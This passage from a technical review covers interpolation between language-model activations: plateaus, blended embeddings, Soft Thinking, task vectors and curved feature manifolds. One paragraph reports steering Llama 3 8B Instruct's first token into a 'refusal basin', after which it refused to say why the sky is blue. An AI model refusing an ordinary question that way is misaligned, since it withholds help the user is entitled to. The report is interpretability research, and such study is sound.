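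Heimersheim tested this in GPT-2 small by rotating activations in random directions while keeping their length fixed. When he started from the activation for real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from a random vector with realistic statistics, the output began to change immediately. He called the flat area around a real activation a plateau. He also claimed that the output changes sooner when the activation moves towards another real activation than in a random direction. He became less confident of this a few months later, after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

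In a comment on the report, Lawrence Chan offered a simpler explanation for the plateaus. He argued that many slightly different inputs call for the same answer, so a model that performs well must give nearly the same output for all of them, while nothing in training requires such stability around a vector that no text produces. Heimersheim found this reasonable but replied that it does not explain how the model achieves the stability. He added that the conversion to word probabilities was not responsible for the contrast between real and random activations, because the contrast disappeared when he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the second.

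Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the mechanism behind the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, again using pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Freezing the attention outputs at their average along the path hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP outputs instead removed the plateaus. The MLPs were also most sensitive to small changes in their input at the boundary.

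Shortened activations do not cause the plateaus either. Shinkle and Heimersheim still found plateaus when they moved along an arc that kept activations from becoming unusually short. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, its normalisation step, gave almost identical curves. But some pairs had fairly straight curves in this model too.

The jump became sharper as the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement grew. A hypothetical example shows how small distortions in each layer can add up to a sharp jump. Let s be the activation's position between the two endpoints, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each layer moves it to 3s² − 2s³. This leaves the endpoints and the exact midpoint in place and pushes every other point towards the nearer endpoint. A point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and then 0.03. After five layers, the middle fifth of the original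 path covers 94% of the distance between the endpoints.

The softmax then sharpens the change further. Suppose the final log-odds rise linearly with s from −5 to +5. With the five layers, the probability of B's answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 6% of the path, compared with 44% without them, which looks like a sudden switch.

### Newer models

The early results came from small models, and Heimersheim was an author on all of them. The best independent evidence comes from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026). This largely different group studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved in small steps along a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output of a few middle layers changed. When both activations came from real text, the rate of change was low near each one and peaked in between.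 There was generally no such peak between two synthetic activations with matching statistics. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

So the jump does not happen between every pair of vectors of roughly the right kind. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had found something related in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They assembled activations from features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks each activation down into a few active features) had extracted. Unlike real activations, the assembled ones had no plateaus around them.

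Finlayson and colleagues also linked the low-speed areas, which they call basins, to the model's output. They moved single activations in Llama along the difference vector from English to Chinese, with the preceding text removed so that it could not influence the result. The most likely next token was English in one basin and Chinese in the other. In their maps of English, Chinese and Greek, the English basin was by far the largest. The midpoint of a path from English to Chinese may therefore still produce English, in which case the path would show both dominance by one endpoint and a switch.

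If basins matter for steering, aiming for the bottom of one should work better than adding the same amount every time. The researchers tested this on 10,000 tokens of English web text. With the best fixed steering strength, the most likely next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time. When they chose the strength separately for each token so that it landed in the next basin, the figure rose to 77.9%. On Wikipedia text, which they had used to tune the fixed strength, the gain was only one percentage point. A well-chosen fixed strength therefore does nearly as well as targeting basins, though basins are useful for predicting where steering will work.

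Steering a single token can be enough to change a whole reply. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved only the activation for the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for later tokens tended to fall in the same basin without further steering. This is one example, but it fits the expectation that an early choice between two characters shapes everything after it.

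*Finding features in transformers* (2026) also narrows the Gemma exception. It reports curves that start flat and then rise in Gemma-2-9B, as well as in Llama and Qwen models, for both internal distance and the change in word probabilities. One of the researchers adds in a comment that in Qwen 3 the output began to change at about the same rotation as the internal response, and that the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% after a rotation of roughly 20 degrees. These experiments start at a real activation and move in a chosen direction instead of interpolating between two prompts, so they show that Gemma has plateaus, but not that it has the flat, jump, flat pattern all the way from one prompt to another.

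### Averages of two directions

Plateaus also affect the sum or average of two steering vectors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturbed activations in six models along 33 difference vectors, including ones for wealth, gender and various languages, and along mixtures of two at a time. They measured how far each perturbation had to go before the output changed by a set amount. Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions, each in units of the amount that is enough by itself. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with the equation

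x^p + y^p = 1.

With p = 2, an even mixture of two directions at right angles has to be exactly as long as either direction alone, and with a larger p it has to be longer. The median p was 2.30 for difference vectors in Gemma-2-9B and about 2.0 for random directions. The result for difference vectors held in all six models.

The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to be about 5% longer than either one alone. Shrinkage matters much more, since the average of two such vectors is 29% shorter than either one. Together, these effects mean the averaged vector needs about one and a half times the steering strength to leave the plateau. At the original strength, it may do almost nothing, even if each vector works well by itself.

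Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the exponent p as evidence of error correction that treats feature directions differently from others. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead come from general robustness learned in training, or from later layers tending to move off-manifold activations back towards the manifold. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the test directions away from those features. Ordinary difference vectors only approximate a model's features, so the penalty for mixing the true features could be larger than 5%.

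## Halfway between two words: mixed token embeddings

Janiak and colleagues interpolated right after the first layer, which mostly mixes the final words of two prompts. A researcher can mix two words more directly by averaging them before the first layer. A language model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's embedding, and looks it up whenever the token appears in the text. If e_A and e_B are the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", the first layer can process

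(1 − t)e_A + t·e_B

just as it processes either word.

Ordinary training never gives the model a mixed embedding as input. Deeper in the network, activations vary with context, so a midpoint there may lie close to an activation from real text. At the input, each token has one fixed embedding, and the average of two is almost certainly not the embedding of a third. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, find it somewhat reassuring that the average stays inside the region that all the embeddings enclose. But a point in that region can still be off-manifold, so this doesn't tell us whether later layers can use the average.

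### Between apples and bananas

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, interpolated between "apples" and "bananas", "cats" and "dogs", and "water" and "juice". They used six open models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, though some of the models split certain words into different numbers of tokens and had to sit out those pairs. The researchers put the blended vector into a sentence where the word would normally go and recorded the probabilities of the next token. For apples and bananas, they found the following:

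- Asked whether the blend is red, the models moved smoothly from "yes" to "no".
- Asked whether it is a fruit, Llama 3 answered "yes" all the way along.
- Asked for its most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 answered "green" partway between "red" and "yellow".
- Told to repeat the word, the models gave noticeable probability only to tokens related to apples and bananas.

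The researchers conclude that the models treat points between words as concepts with their own properties. They argue that the answers remain sensible even though no token matches the input, and that "green" is neither the apple's colour nor the banana's.

Most of these answers don't support such a strong conclusion. Both endpoints are fruits, so almost any account predicts "yes" in between. Smoothness is also uninformative by itself, because a neural network is a continuous function and its probabilities can't jump. A more useful measure is how much of the path the change takes up.

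A mixture would divide the answers between "red" and "yellow", and intermediate behaviour would give "orange", so neither explains "green". But many apples are green, and so are unripe bananas, so "green" is probably the second most likely answer for both fruits. Suppose "green" has a probability of 9% for apples and 6% for bananas, each fruit's usual colour has 0.1% for the other fruit, and no other colour is possible. The geometric average then gives "green" about 55% at the midpoint, just as "the" ranked first between "Paris" and "Berlin". This calculation is exact only at the last layer, but it shows that a model could answer "green" without any concept of an apple-banana.

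Marro and colleagues also ran a larger test with 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair, taking 40 steps along each path. The two versions of a question had to contain the same number of tokens, which left about 59% of the cases usable. In 21% of those, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. The share was about 10% in Gemma 2 and 32% in Llama 3. The researchers say that simple interpolation cannot explain this. The result rules out a true mixture in those cases, because a weighted average of two numbers always lies between them. But a geometric average can leave the range when other answers gain or lose probability along the path.

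They also found that the steepest part of each curve was, on average, 6.2 times as steep as a straight line between the curve's lowest and highest values. An S-curve that steep goes from 10% to 90% over about 18% of the path, which is fairly abrupt but not quite a sudden switch. The average is only a rough guide because it includes questions with the same answer at both ends, where dividing by a tiny range can inflate the figure.

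### Blood, grass and sky

Newer models change much more sharply. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) blended three words for things of different colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and asked for the blend's colour. The first word had half the weight and the others a quarter each, so a mixture would produce "red" half the time. The probability of "red" was 99.5%, averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question. Backour repeated the test with 325 weightings in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, and nearly all produced almost purely one colour, with narrow boundaries between the colours.

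The softmax alone is unlikely to explain this. Suppose that, given any one of the words alone, the model assigns 99% probability to that word's colour and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging the logits with the same weights would then give "red" about 65%. To reach 99.5%, the model would have to make each word's own colour about 25 billion times as likely as either of the others when given that word alone.

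Backour's measurements inside the network point the same way. For a blend of two words, let h(t) be the activation at some layer. Its position between the endpoints is

[h(t) − h(0)] · [h(1) − h(0)] / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²,

which equals t if the layers so far have preserved the blend. Backour turned the average error into a score, which is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a hard switch at the midpoint. In Qwen3.5-4B the score fell from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.51 a quarter of the way through the network and 0.33 at the end. Networks of the same design with random weights did better at the end, and so did smaller models:

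| Model | Score after training | Score with random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Janiak and colleagues also found that training and model size made the jump steeper for pairs of prompts. The architecture causes some of the distortion, and training adds much more. The effect of training may explain why Marro and colleagues saw gentler curves, since their models were older. But they also asked different questions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

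### Soft Thinking

Blended words have a practical use in reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Normally the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one token and reads it back as the next input, which discards the alternatives. *Soft Thinking* (2025) proposes keeping them. Each step of the method works as follows:

1. The model computes the probabilities of the next token as usual.
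2. The program drops the unlikely tokens and rescales the rest to sum to one.
3. It multiplies each remaining token's embedding by its probability and adds up the results.
4. The sum becomes the next input.

If the model assigns 60% probability to "add" and 40% to "multiply", the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply". This blending requires no training and stops when a marker for the end of the reasoning becomes the most likely token. The model then writes its answer in ordinary words.

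The hope is that the model will "implicitly explore multiple reasoning paths in parallel", one for each word in the blend. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, spell out the assumption behind it. Let p(r) be the probability of next word r, and P(answer | r) the probability of a given final answer if the model continues from r. Averaged over all the ways the reasoning could continue, the answer's probability is

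Σ p(r) · P(answer | r).

Soft Thinking averages the words' embeddings first and computes P(answer | Σ p(r)·e_r) instead. The two are equal if the rest of the network responds linearly to the embedding over the whole distance between the words. The method therefore assumes that a blend of words produces a mixture of the outputs each word would produce. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation fails when the probability is spread widely over different words.

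### How far the largest component decides

*Soft Thinking* reports better accuracy and shorter reasoning on mathematics and coding problems. Wu and colleagues used the same implementation on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and mostly found the opposite. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. "Greedy" means always picking the most likely token, and the last column shows a variant with added randomness.

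| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

To find out why, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. They ran the model on the blend, on its most likely token alone and on its second most likely token alone, and compared the predictions. The blend's predictions were nearly identical to the top token's and often differed from the second token's by close to the maximum possible amount.

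This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the blends were almost entirely one word. *The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured the spread of the weights in the same model and found an average entropy of 0.18 nats. A blend of two words with that entropy would be more than 95% one word. The paper also replaced single blends with their top token and found that the model's internal activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals. It interprets this as the blend collapsing in the early layers, but the blend was usually close to a single word before it reached them. Even when the weights were spread more evenly, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks rather than competing lines of reasoning.

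A better test by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem. They picked steps where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, then set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer's activation to see which words score highest. They then counted how many of each single token's top five words appeared among the blend's top ten, a list long enough to hold both sets. Both counts rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's count kept rising until all five of its words appeared, while the second token's count fell. The second count never reached zero, which the researchers attribute to words the two sets had in common.

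So a 40% share of the input had little effect on the output. This could mean either that the output switches from one word to the other near the midpoint or that one of the words dominates, but Backour's sweep over many weightings suggests a switch.

### The feedback loop

Soft Thinking also feeds each output back in as the next input, so small distortions accumulate. If the largest component determines the next prediction, the continuations of the other words get too little weight to carry into another step. Wu and colleagues checked this by joining the top tokens from every step of Soft Thinking into a text, which overlapped far more with greedy reasoning than ordinary sampled reasoning did. The overlap declined as the reasoning went on, so the smaller components did have some influence.

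Backour shows that the feedback would destroy the blend even if the network preserved it perfectly. Consider two words, A and B, with weight t on B. Suppose that after B the model prefers B's continuation to A's by c units of log-odds, and that after A it prefers A's by the same amount. If the logits mix linearly, the weight on B's continuation at the next step is

t_next = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(2t − 1))).

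An even blend stays even, but what happens to any other blend depends on whether c is above or below 2. With c = 4, a starting weight of 0.55 grows to 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97 in five steps. With c = 1, a starting weight of 0.70 shrinks to 0.60, then 0.55, and continues towards an even split. The second case also loses information, because starting weights of 0.70 and 0.30 both end up at an even split, though that result may look like successful mixing.

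To measure c in real models, Backour ran Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B on each word separately for 50 steps and mixed only the final logits. c was mostly above 2, so whichever word started slightly ahead tended to take over. Dividing the logits by a constant to lower c produced the opposite failure, and the switch between the two failures occurred near c = 2, as predicted.

To fix this, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities before computing the blend. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token ranks first exactly as often as its original probability implies. This beat ordinary sampling by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average, as the table shows. But the noise mainly varies which word has the most weight in the blend, so the improvement over plain Soft Thinking doesn't require the model to follow two words at once.

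### Models trained on mixed inputs

Training on single tokens doesn't require a model to handle blends, so training on blends might fix the problem. Zheng and colleagues tried this with a reinforcement learning method called SofT-GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times with noisy blends as its intermediate steps, and the method then makes the noise behind the successful attempts more likely. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with the same models trained by the standard method on ordinary tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy on a single attempt was only 0.13 percentage points higher with SofT-GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher.

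The second gain is useful, but it concerns variety between attempts. A model that follows only one line of reasoning in each attempt, but a different one each time, would also show this gain.

The temperature setting also kept the blends close to single words. Temperature controls how evenly the method spreads the weights, and Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that setting, a token that leads another by 0.5 in noisy log-probability gets about 150 times the other's weight. When they raised the temperature to 0.25, training collapsed. They suspect the more even blends fell outside the range of inputs the model could interpret.

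They cite a step in one worked problem, where the blend consisted mainly of "No" and "Yeah", as evidence that the trained model keeps several branches of reasoning open. They found no such blend in the untrained model's reasoning on 1,319 problems. They also found that the model's next-token probabilities stayed spread out during training, whereas standard training concentrated them on single tokens. Both observations concern what the model puts into the blend and don't show that the later layers use both words. Showing that would take something like the 0.6 and 0.4 test on the trained model.

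*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) makes the stronger claim, based on its own analysis, that its blended tokens combine several chains of reasoning instead of compressing one. Its method trains a model to compress stretches of written reasoning into these tokens, which must contain enough information to reconstruct the steps that follow. This made the reasoning 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter, but that result alone is consistent with the tokens either combining several chains or compressing one.

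Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested a related method, Coconut, which feeds the model's last activation back as the next input without converting it into words. The task was a logic puzzle that gives facts about made-up categories, such as "Every dax is a wug", and asks, for example, whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The puzzle's designers meant it to reward exploring several paths at once. GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut got 99% right, but it got the same score when the researchers removed the intermediate steps. Removing them lowered the scores of three other fine-tuned models by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first step, so the models had found a shortcut instead of using the extra steps to search.

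The results were different for small models trained from scratch with Coconut on a simplified version of the puzzle with only 40 tokens. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with the intermediate steps and 13.8% without them, so the steps were necessary, but these scores don't show that the steps held several options. The evidence for that comes from reading the activations, which spread their weight over the correct next step and its alternatives. In their last layers, these models also narrowed down to one token much less than the pretrained models did. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore suspect that ordinary next-token training teaches a model to commit to a single word.

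If so, a simple adjustment to a pretrained model's inputs is unlikely to undo the habit. Backour proves that a correction that keeps a blend intact generally has to change with the context, and that it can need more information about the context as the number of words in the blend grows.

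## Halfway between two tasks: mixed task vectors

A pretrained model that receives a blend of two words mostly continues as if it had received only one of them. Blends of two tasks preserve both components much better, and they are the clearest known case in which interpolating between two representations gives a language model's output that resembles a mixture.

### Task vectors

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". A model can infer from the examples that it should write the opposite of each word. In 2023, Hendel and others found that the activation at the last arrow holds much of what the model has inferred. If a researcher records this activation and inserts it at the arrow of a prompt with no examples, such as "big →", the model will usually give the opposite of "big".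 An activation that can transfer a task in this way is called a task vector.

Inserting the vector replaces everything the model had computed at the arrow, but later layers can still read "big" from its own position. The vector therefore only has to specify the task. This makes tasks convenient to interpolate, because averaging two task vectors doesn't change the question.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiments in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. For each task, they averaged the activations from 100 prompts with 60 worked examples each. They then inserted the average into new prompts without examples, trying every layer and keeping the one that gave the most correct answers. In Llama-3 8B, this was layer 14 for copying tasks and layer 19 for translation. This procedure tests the endpoints and the midpoint with the same intervention, but the best layer for a single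 task may not be the best one for a blend.

### Two tasks in one prompt

Xiong and colleagues first mixed tasks without changing any activations. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of three or four tasks. Each prompt contained 20 examples of each task in a set, in random order, followed by a new question. In one set, the tasks were to add two numbers and give the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave 52% probability to one of the four correct answers and between 11% and 22% to each of the others. In all four sets, every model gave a noticeable median probability to the answers for at least two tasks.

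The proportions of the models' answers only loosely matched those of the examples. Llama-3 70B was biased toward digits and Qwen-1.5 72B toward English words, although all four kinds of answer were equally common in the prompt. When the tasks were to give a word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case, all three models gave almost no last-letter answers.

Larger models in the Qwen-1.5 family matched the proportions better in a test with six arithmetic tasks, such as doubling a number or squaring it, but they may still have been far off. A critic on an online forum read the best KL divergence for six equally common tasks as about 1.5. Depending on which distribution comes first in the formula, that could mean the model gave almost no probability to three of the six tasks, or more than 90% to a single answer.

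A small model trained from scratch did better. Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters to retrieve one character from a string of eight, with only one retrieval task per prompt. They then gave it prompts in which half the examples retrieved the second character and half the sixth. The model gave each of the two answers a probability of about 50%. It could weigh two tasks against each other even though training never required it to, since a single example was enough to identify the task.

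Xiong and colleagues trained another model on ten tasks that add a number from 0 to 9, and tested it on prompts that mixed "add 2" with "add 6". The task halfway between them is "add 4", which the model had also learned. The model divided its probability between adding 2 and adding 6, as a mixture would. That is also the sensible response, since every example in the prompt rules out adding 4. They didn't test whether the average of the two task vectors would produce the same result for this pair.

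### Averaging the vectors

In Llama-3 8B, when a prompt contained examples of two tasks, its activation lay roughly on the line between the two task vectors, at a position that depended on the proportion of each task. With equal numbers of examples from three tasks, it lay near the middle of the triangle formed by their task vectors. The plots show only the two directions that best separate the tasks, so they can't show how far the activations stray from the line in other directions. Still, they suggest that the midpoint between two task vectors resembles a state that ordinary text can produce, unlike the midpoint between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas".

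Xiong and colleagues then inserted

(1 − t)v_A + t·v_B

into prompts without examples, where v_A and v_B are the task vectors. They varied t and averaged the probabilities of the two correct answers over 100 questions at each value. In one pair of tasks, the model had to copy either the first or the second of two numbers. In the other, it had to translate a two-digit number into German or Italian. For comparison, they also ran ordinary prompts in which t was the proportion of examples from task B.

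Both methods gave probability to both answers over part of the range, but the averaged vectors gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than the mixed prompts did, and the probabilities of the two answers followed t less linearly. In the translation pair, irrelevant outputs took up a large share of the total probability, though the German and Italian answers were usually still the two most likely outputs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging task vectors is enough to make a model do two tasks at once, but does not fully explain how a model does this with a mixed prompt.

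We would expect both differences if the output were closer to a geometric average than to a true mixture. Irrelevant words would then gain probability near the midpoint, as "the" did between "Paris" and "Berlin".

There are other possible explanations. The researchers inserted the average at one position and one layer, whereas with a mixed prompt, later layers can still attend to the examples. Some of the irrelevant output may also come from flaws in the original task vectors rather than from averaging them, since *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that vectors trained directly for a task are more accurate than those taken from a model's activations.

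Xiong and colleagues give no numbers for the slopes or crossing points of the curves, and averages over 100 questions could again look gradual even if individual questions switch sharply. Both translations were usually among the top two outputs, which is some evidence against such switches, but an answer can rank second with very little probability.

### What later work adds

Later research offers a good explanation of why averages of task vectors form. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied function vectors, which are closely related to task vectors. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads (the units that make up an attention block), and researchers add it to the activation rather than replacing the activation. Wang and colleagues extracted a vector for each example by blocking attention so that the last token could attend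 only to that example and the question. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these vectors was very close to the function vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

Each of these prompts used examples from only one task, so the experiment did not test mixing directly. But if every example contributes its own vector to a sum, a prompt with examples of two tasks should produce something close to a weighted average of the two task vectors. This should happen even if the model never saw mixed prompts in training.

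The weights also help explain why models don't follow the proportions of the examples. The attention heads gave more weight to recent examples and less to ambiguous ones, such as those that fit both "change the letters" and "leave the word as it is". Ten examples of one task can therefore have more influence than ten of another.

An average inside the model is only useful if the later layers can turn it into a mixture of outputs. The best evidence that they can is in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026). They trained small transformers on sequences from a few hidden sources, treating each source as a task. In the simplest case, each sequence was a series of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model had to work out which one. In the middle layers, the activation was close to a weighted average of the three task vectors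 (plus terms for the position and the latest roll), and the weights were close to the true probability of each die given the rolls so far.

They then replaced these weights with random ones and compared the model's predictions with the mixture that the new weights implied. The KL divergence fell from 0.11 without the intervention to 0.03 with it, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences in which each token depends on the previous one. As a control, they used wrong vectors from the same plane, which left the divergence between 0.14 and 0.20. So the predictions depend on the particular task vectors, not just on the plane that contains them.

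This comes close to demonstrating mixing directly, but the remaining error is large enough to matter, because a mixture and a geometric average can be nearly the same. If two dice are each biased towards a different face, landing on it half the time and on every other face a tenth of the time, their mixture differs from their geometric average by a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Pairs of tasks with completely different answers would be a stricter test.

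Yan and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two more transformer blocks are enough to turn an average of task vectors into the correct mixture. The theorem shows that such a network can exist, but not that training will produce it. Models trained on many different sources also learned to handle new ones, but they used directions almost at right angles to the task vectors. Moving between two task vectors therefore changes how much weight the model gives to each known task, and there is little reason to expect it to produce a new task.

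The evidence from pretrained models is weaker because Yan and colleagues only observed them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 statements by one of three personas and expressed its activation as a weighted combination of three persona vectors. The weight on the correct persona rose from a third to 0.95. This is how a belief about the speaker should behave, but they acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether steering along these vectors changes the output accordingly.

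A single vector may also be too simple for many tasks. Dong and colleagues propose that an inserted task vector acts like one worked example, made by combining the original examples. If so, it should fail on tasks that no single example can specify, and they found that language models did fail on a set of such tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina tested 3,096 tasks on Llama-3-8B and found that complex tasks relied on several vectors, one for each subtask. The average of two vectors is therefore a reasonable model of being halfway between two simple tasks, but it may not extend to something as complex as writing in character.

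### One token and a whole text

A model can assign probability to two answers when predicting the next token, but it can write only one token at each position. Once it has written "cent", the first word of 174 in French, the next word should be "soixante", and the Spanish and English answers are no longer possible. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse" and treat it as an obstacle to using a model for several tasks at once.

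Within a single answer, though, a mixture should produce this collapse. If a model replies in French half the time and in Spanish the other half, each reply is still in one language. Xiong and colleagues computed the probability of a long answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model can therefore give substantial probability to two long answers even if it is undecided only at the first token.

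Over a series of answers, a collapse would be more surprising. Suppose a model chooses each task with probability equal to its share of the examples, and its own answers count as further examples. The same forum critic pointed out that this is a Pólya urn, a process in probability theory in which one draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. Starting from 20 examples of each task, either task's long-run share would be between about 35% and 65% in 95% of runs. A model that settled on one task would have to be giving too much weight to whichever task was ahead.

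Some texts can blend the two endpoints and still be reasonable answers. In 2023 a researcher posted informal experiments with FLAN-T5, a model that processes its input with one stack of layers (the encoder) and generates its output with another. The researcher fine-tuned it to describe feelings and list ingredients. While the model processed one question, the researcher multiplied the activations from another question by a factor m and added them after one of the encoder's blocks. Because the next block rescales its input, this is similar to interpolating with t = m/(1 + m), so m = 1 is roughly the midpoint.

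One pair of questions asked how someone would feel after winning a poetry competition and after breaking a leg. At m = 0.1 the answer was the same as for the competition alone. At m = 1 it included "pain, surprise, and a sense of triumph", and at m = 10 it was mostly about the injury. Another mix, halfway between tacos and chicken pie, produced a list of ingredients with both chicken and tortillas. These are single, unscored outputs from a small model fine-tuned for the purpose, so they show that a coherent blend is possible but not how often it happens.

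Another pair in the same experiments gave a different result. The ingredients for a ham sandwich and a cheese sandwich were identical except for the ham and the cheese. At m = 1, the model listed all the shared ingredients (bread, lettuce, tomato, mayonnaise, mustard, salt and pepper) but neither ham nor cheese.

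## Halfway between two days or two numbers: straight and curved paths

Days and numbers have agreed halfway points, unlike tacos and chicken pie. Wednesday is halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, and 500 is halfway between 300 and 700. Researchers can therefore check whether a path between the activations for two days or two numbers passes through the values in between. A straight path often skips them, because the activations for ordered concepts tend to lie along a curve.

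### The weekday circle

The best-known curve of this kind is a circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found it by clustering sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one cluster contained the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and another contained the months in the same arrangement.

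A model can contain such a circle and still do poorly at arithmetic with days. GPT-2 correctly completed only 8 of 49 sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", whereas Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Engels and colleagues therefore intervened in the two larger models. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation's position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

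They also moved the activation to points where no day lies, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius. In Mistral, the angle determined which day ranked first. A point halfway between the centre and Wednesday should therefore still act as Wednesday. They recorded only the top-ranked day, which may have had a much lower probability near the centre.

### A shortcut across the circle

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, they are about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154.3. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is at 77.1 degrees, exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its distance from the centre is only cos 77.1° ≈ 0.22, or 22% of the radius. The midpoint is farther out when the days are closer together, at 90% of the radius for neighbours and 62% for days that are two apart, such as Tuesday and Thursday.

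The direction also changes unevenly along the line:

| t | Straight path: angle | Straight path: length | Around the circle: angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 12° | 0.54 | 39° |
| 0.4 | 36° | 0.30 | 62° |
| 0.5 | 77° | 0.22 | 77° |
| 0.6 | 118° | 0.30 | 93° |
| 0.75 | 143° | 0.54 | 116° |
| 1 | 154° | 1.00 | 154° |

The vector does more than half of its turning in the middle fifth of the straight path, where it is shortest. If the model always output the day closest in direction, its output would be "Monday" for the first 36% of the straight path, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" for 14% each, and "Thursday" for the rest. On the path around the circle, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" would each take up a third.

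Length here means distance from the circle's centre. That centre is usually far from the zero point of activation space because all activations share a large offset. Monday and Thursday therefore lie in nearly the same direction from zero, so SLERP on the raw activations gives almost the same path as a straight line. To follow the circle, the path has to rotate around the circle's centre.

Two points on a circle are also connected by two paths. Friday is four days after Monday but three days before the next Monday, so the halfway point could be Wednesday or the middle of the weekend. The straight line from Monday to Friday passes on the weekend side of the circle's center. A researcher has to choose a direction as well as two endpoints to define "halfway" on a circle.

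### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions about weekdays ("What day is two days after Monday?"), months, letters and ages. The experiment went as follows:

1. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question in layer 28 of 32, and reduced it to its 64 main components.
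2. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day, month, letter or age.
3. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through given points, to these averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
4. They steered from one average to another through 50 points, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each point they recorded the probabilities of the possible answers, averaged over 16 questions.

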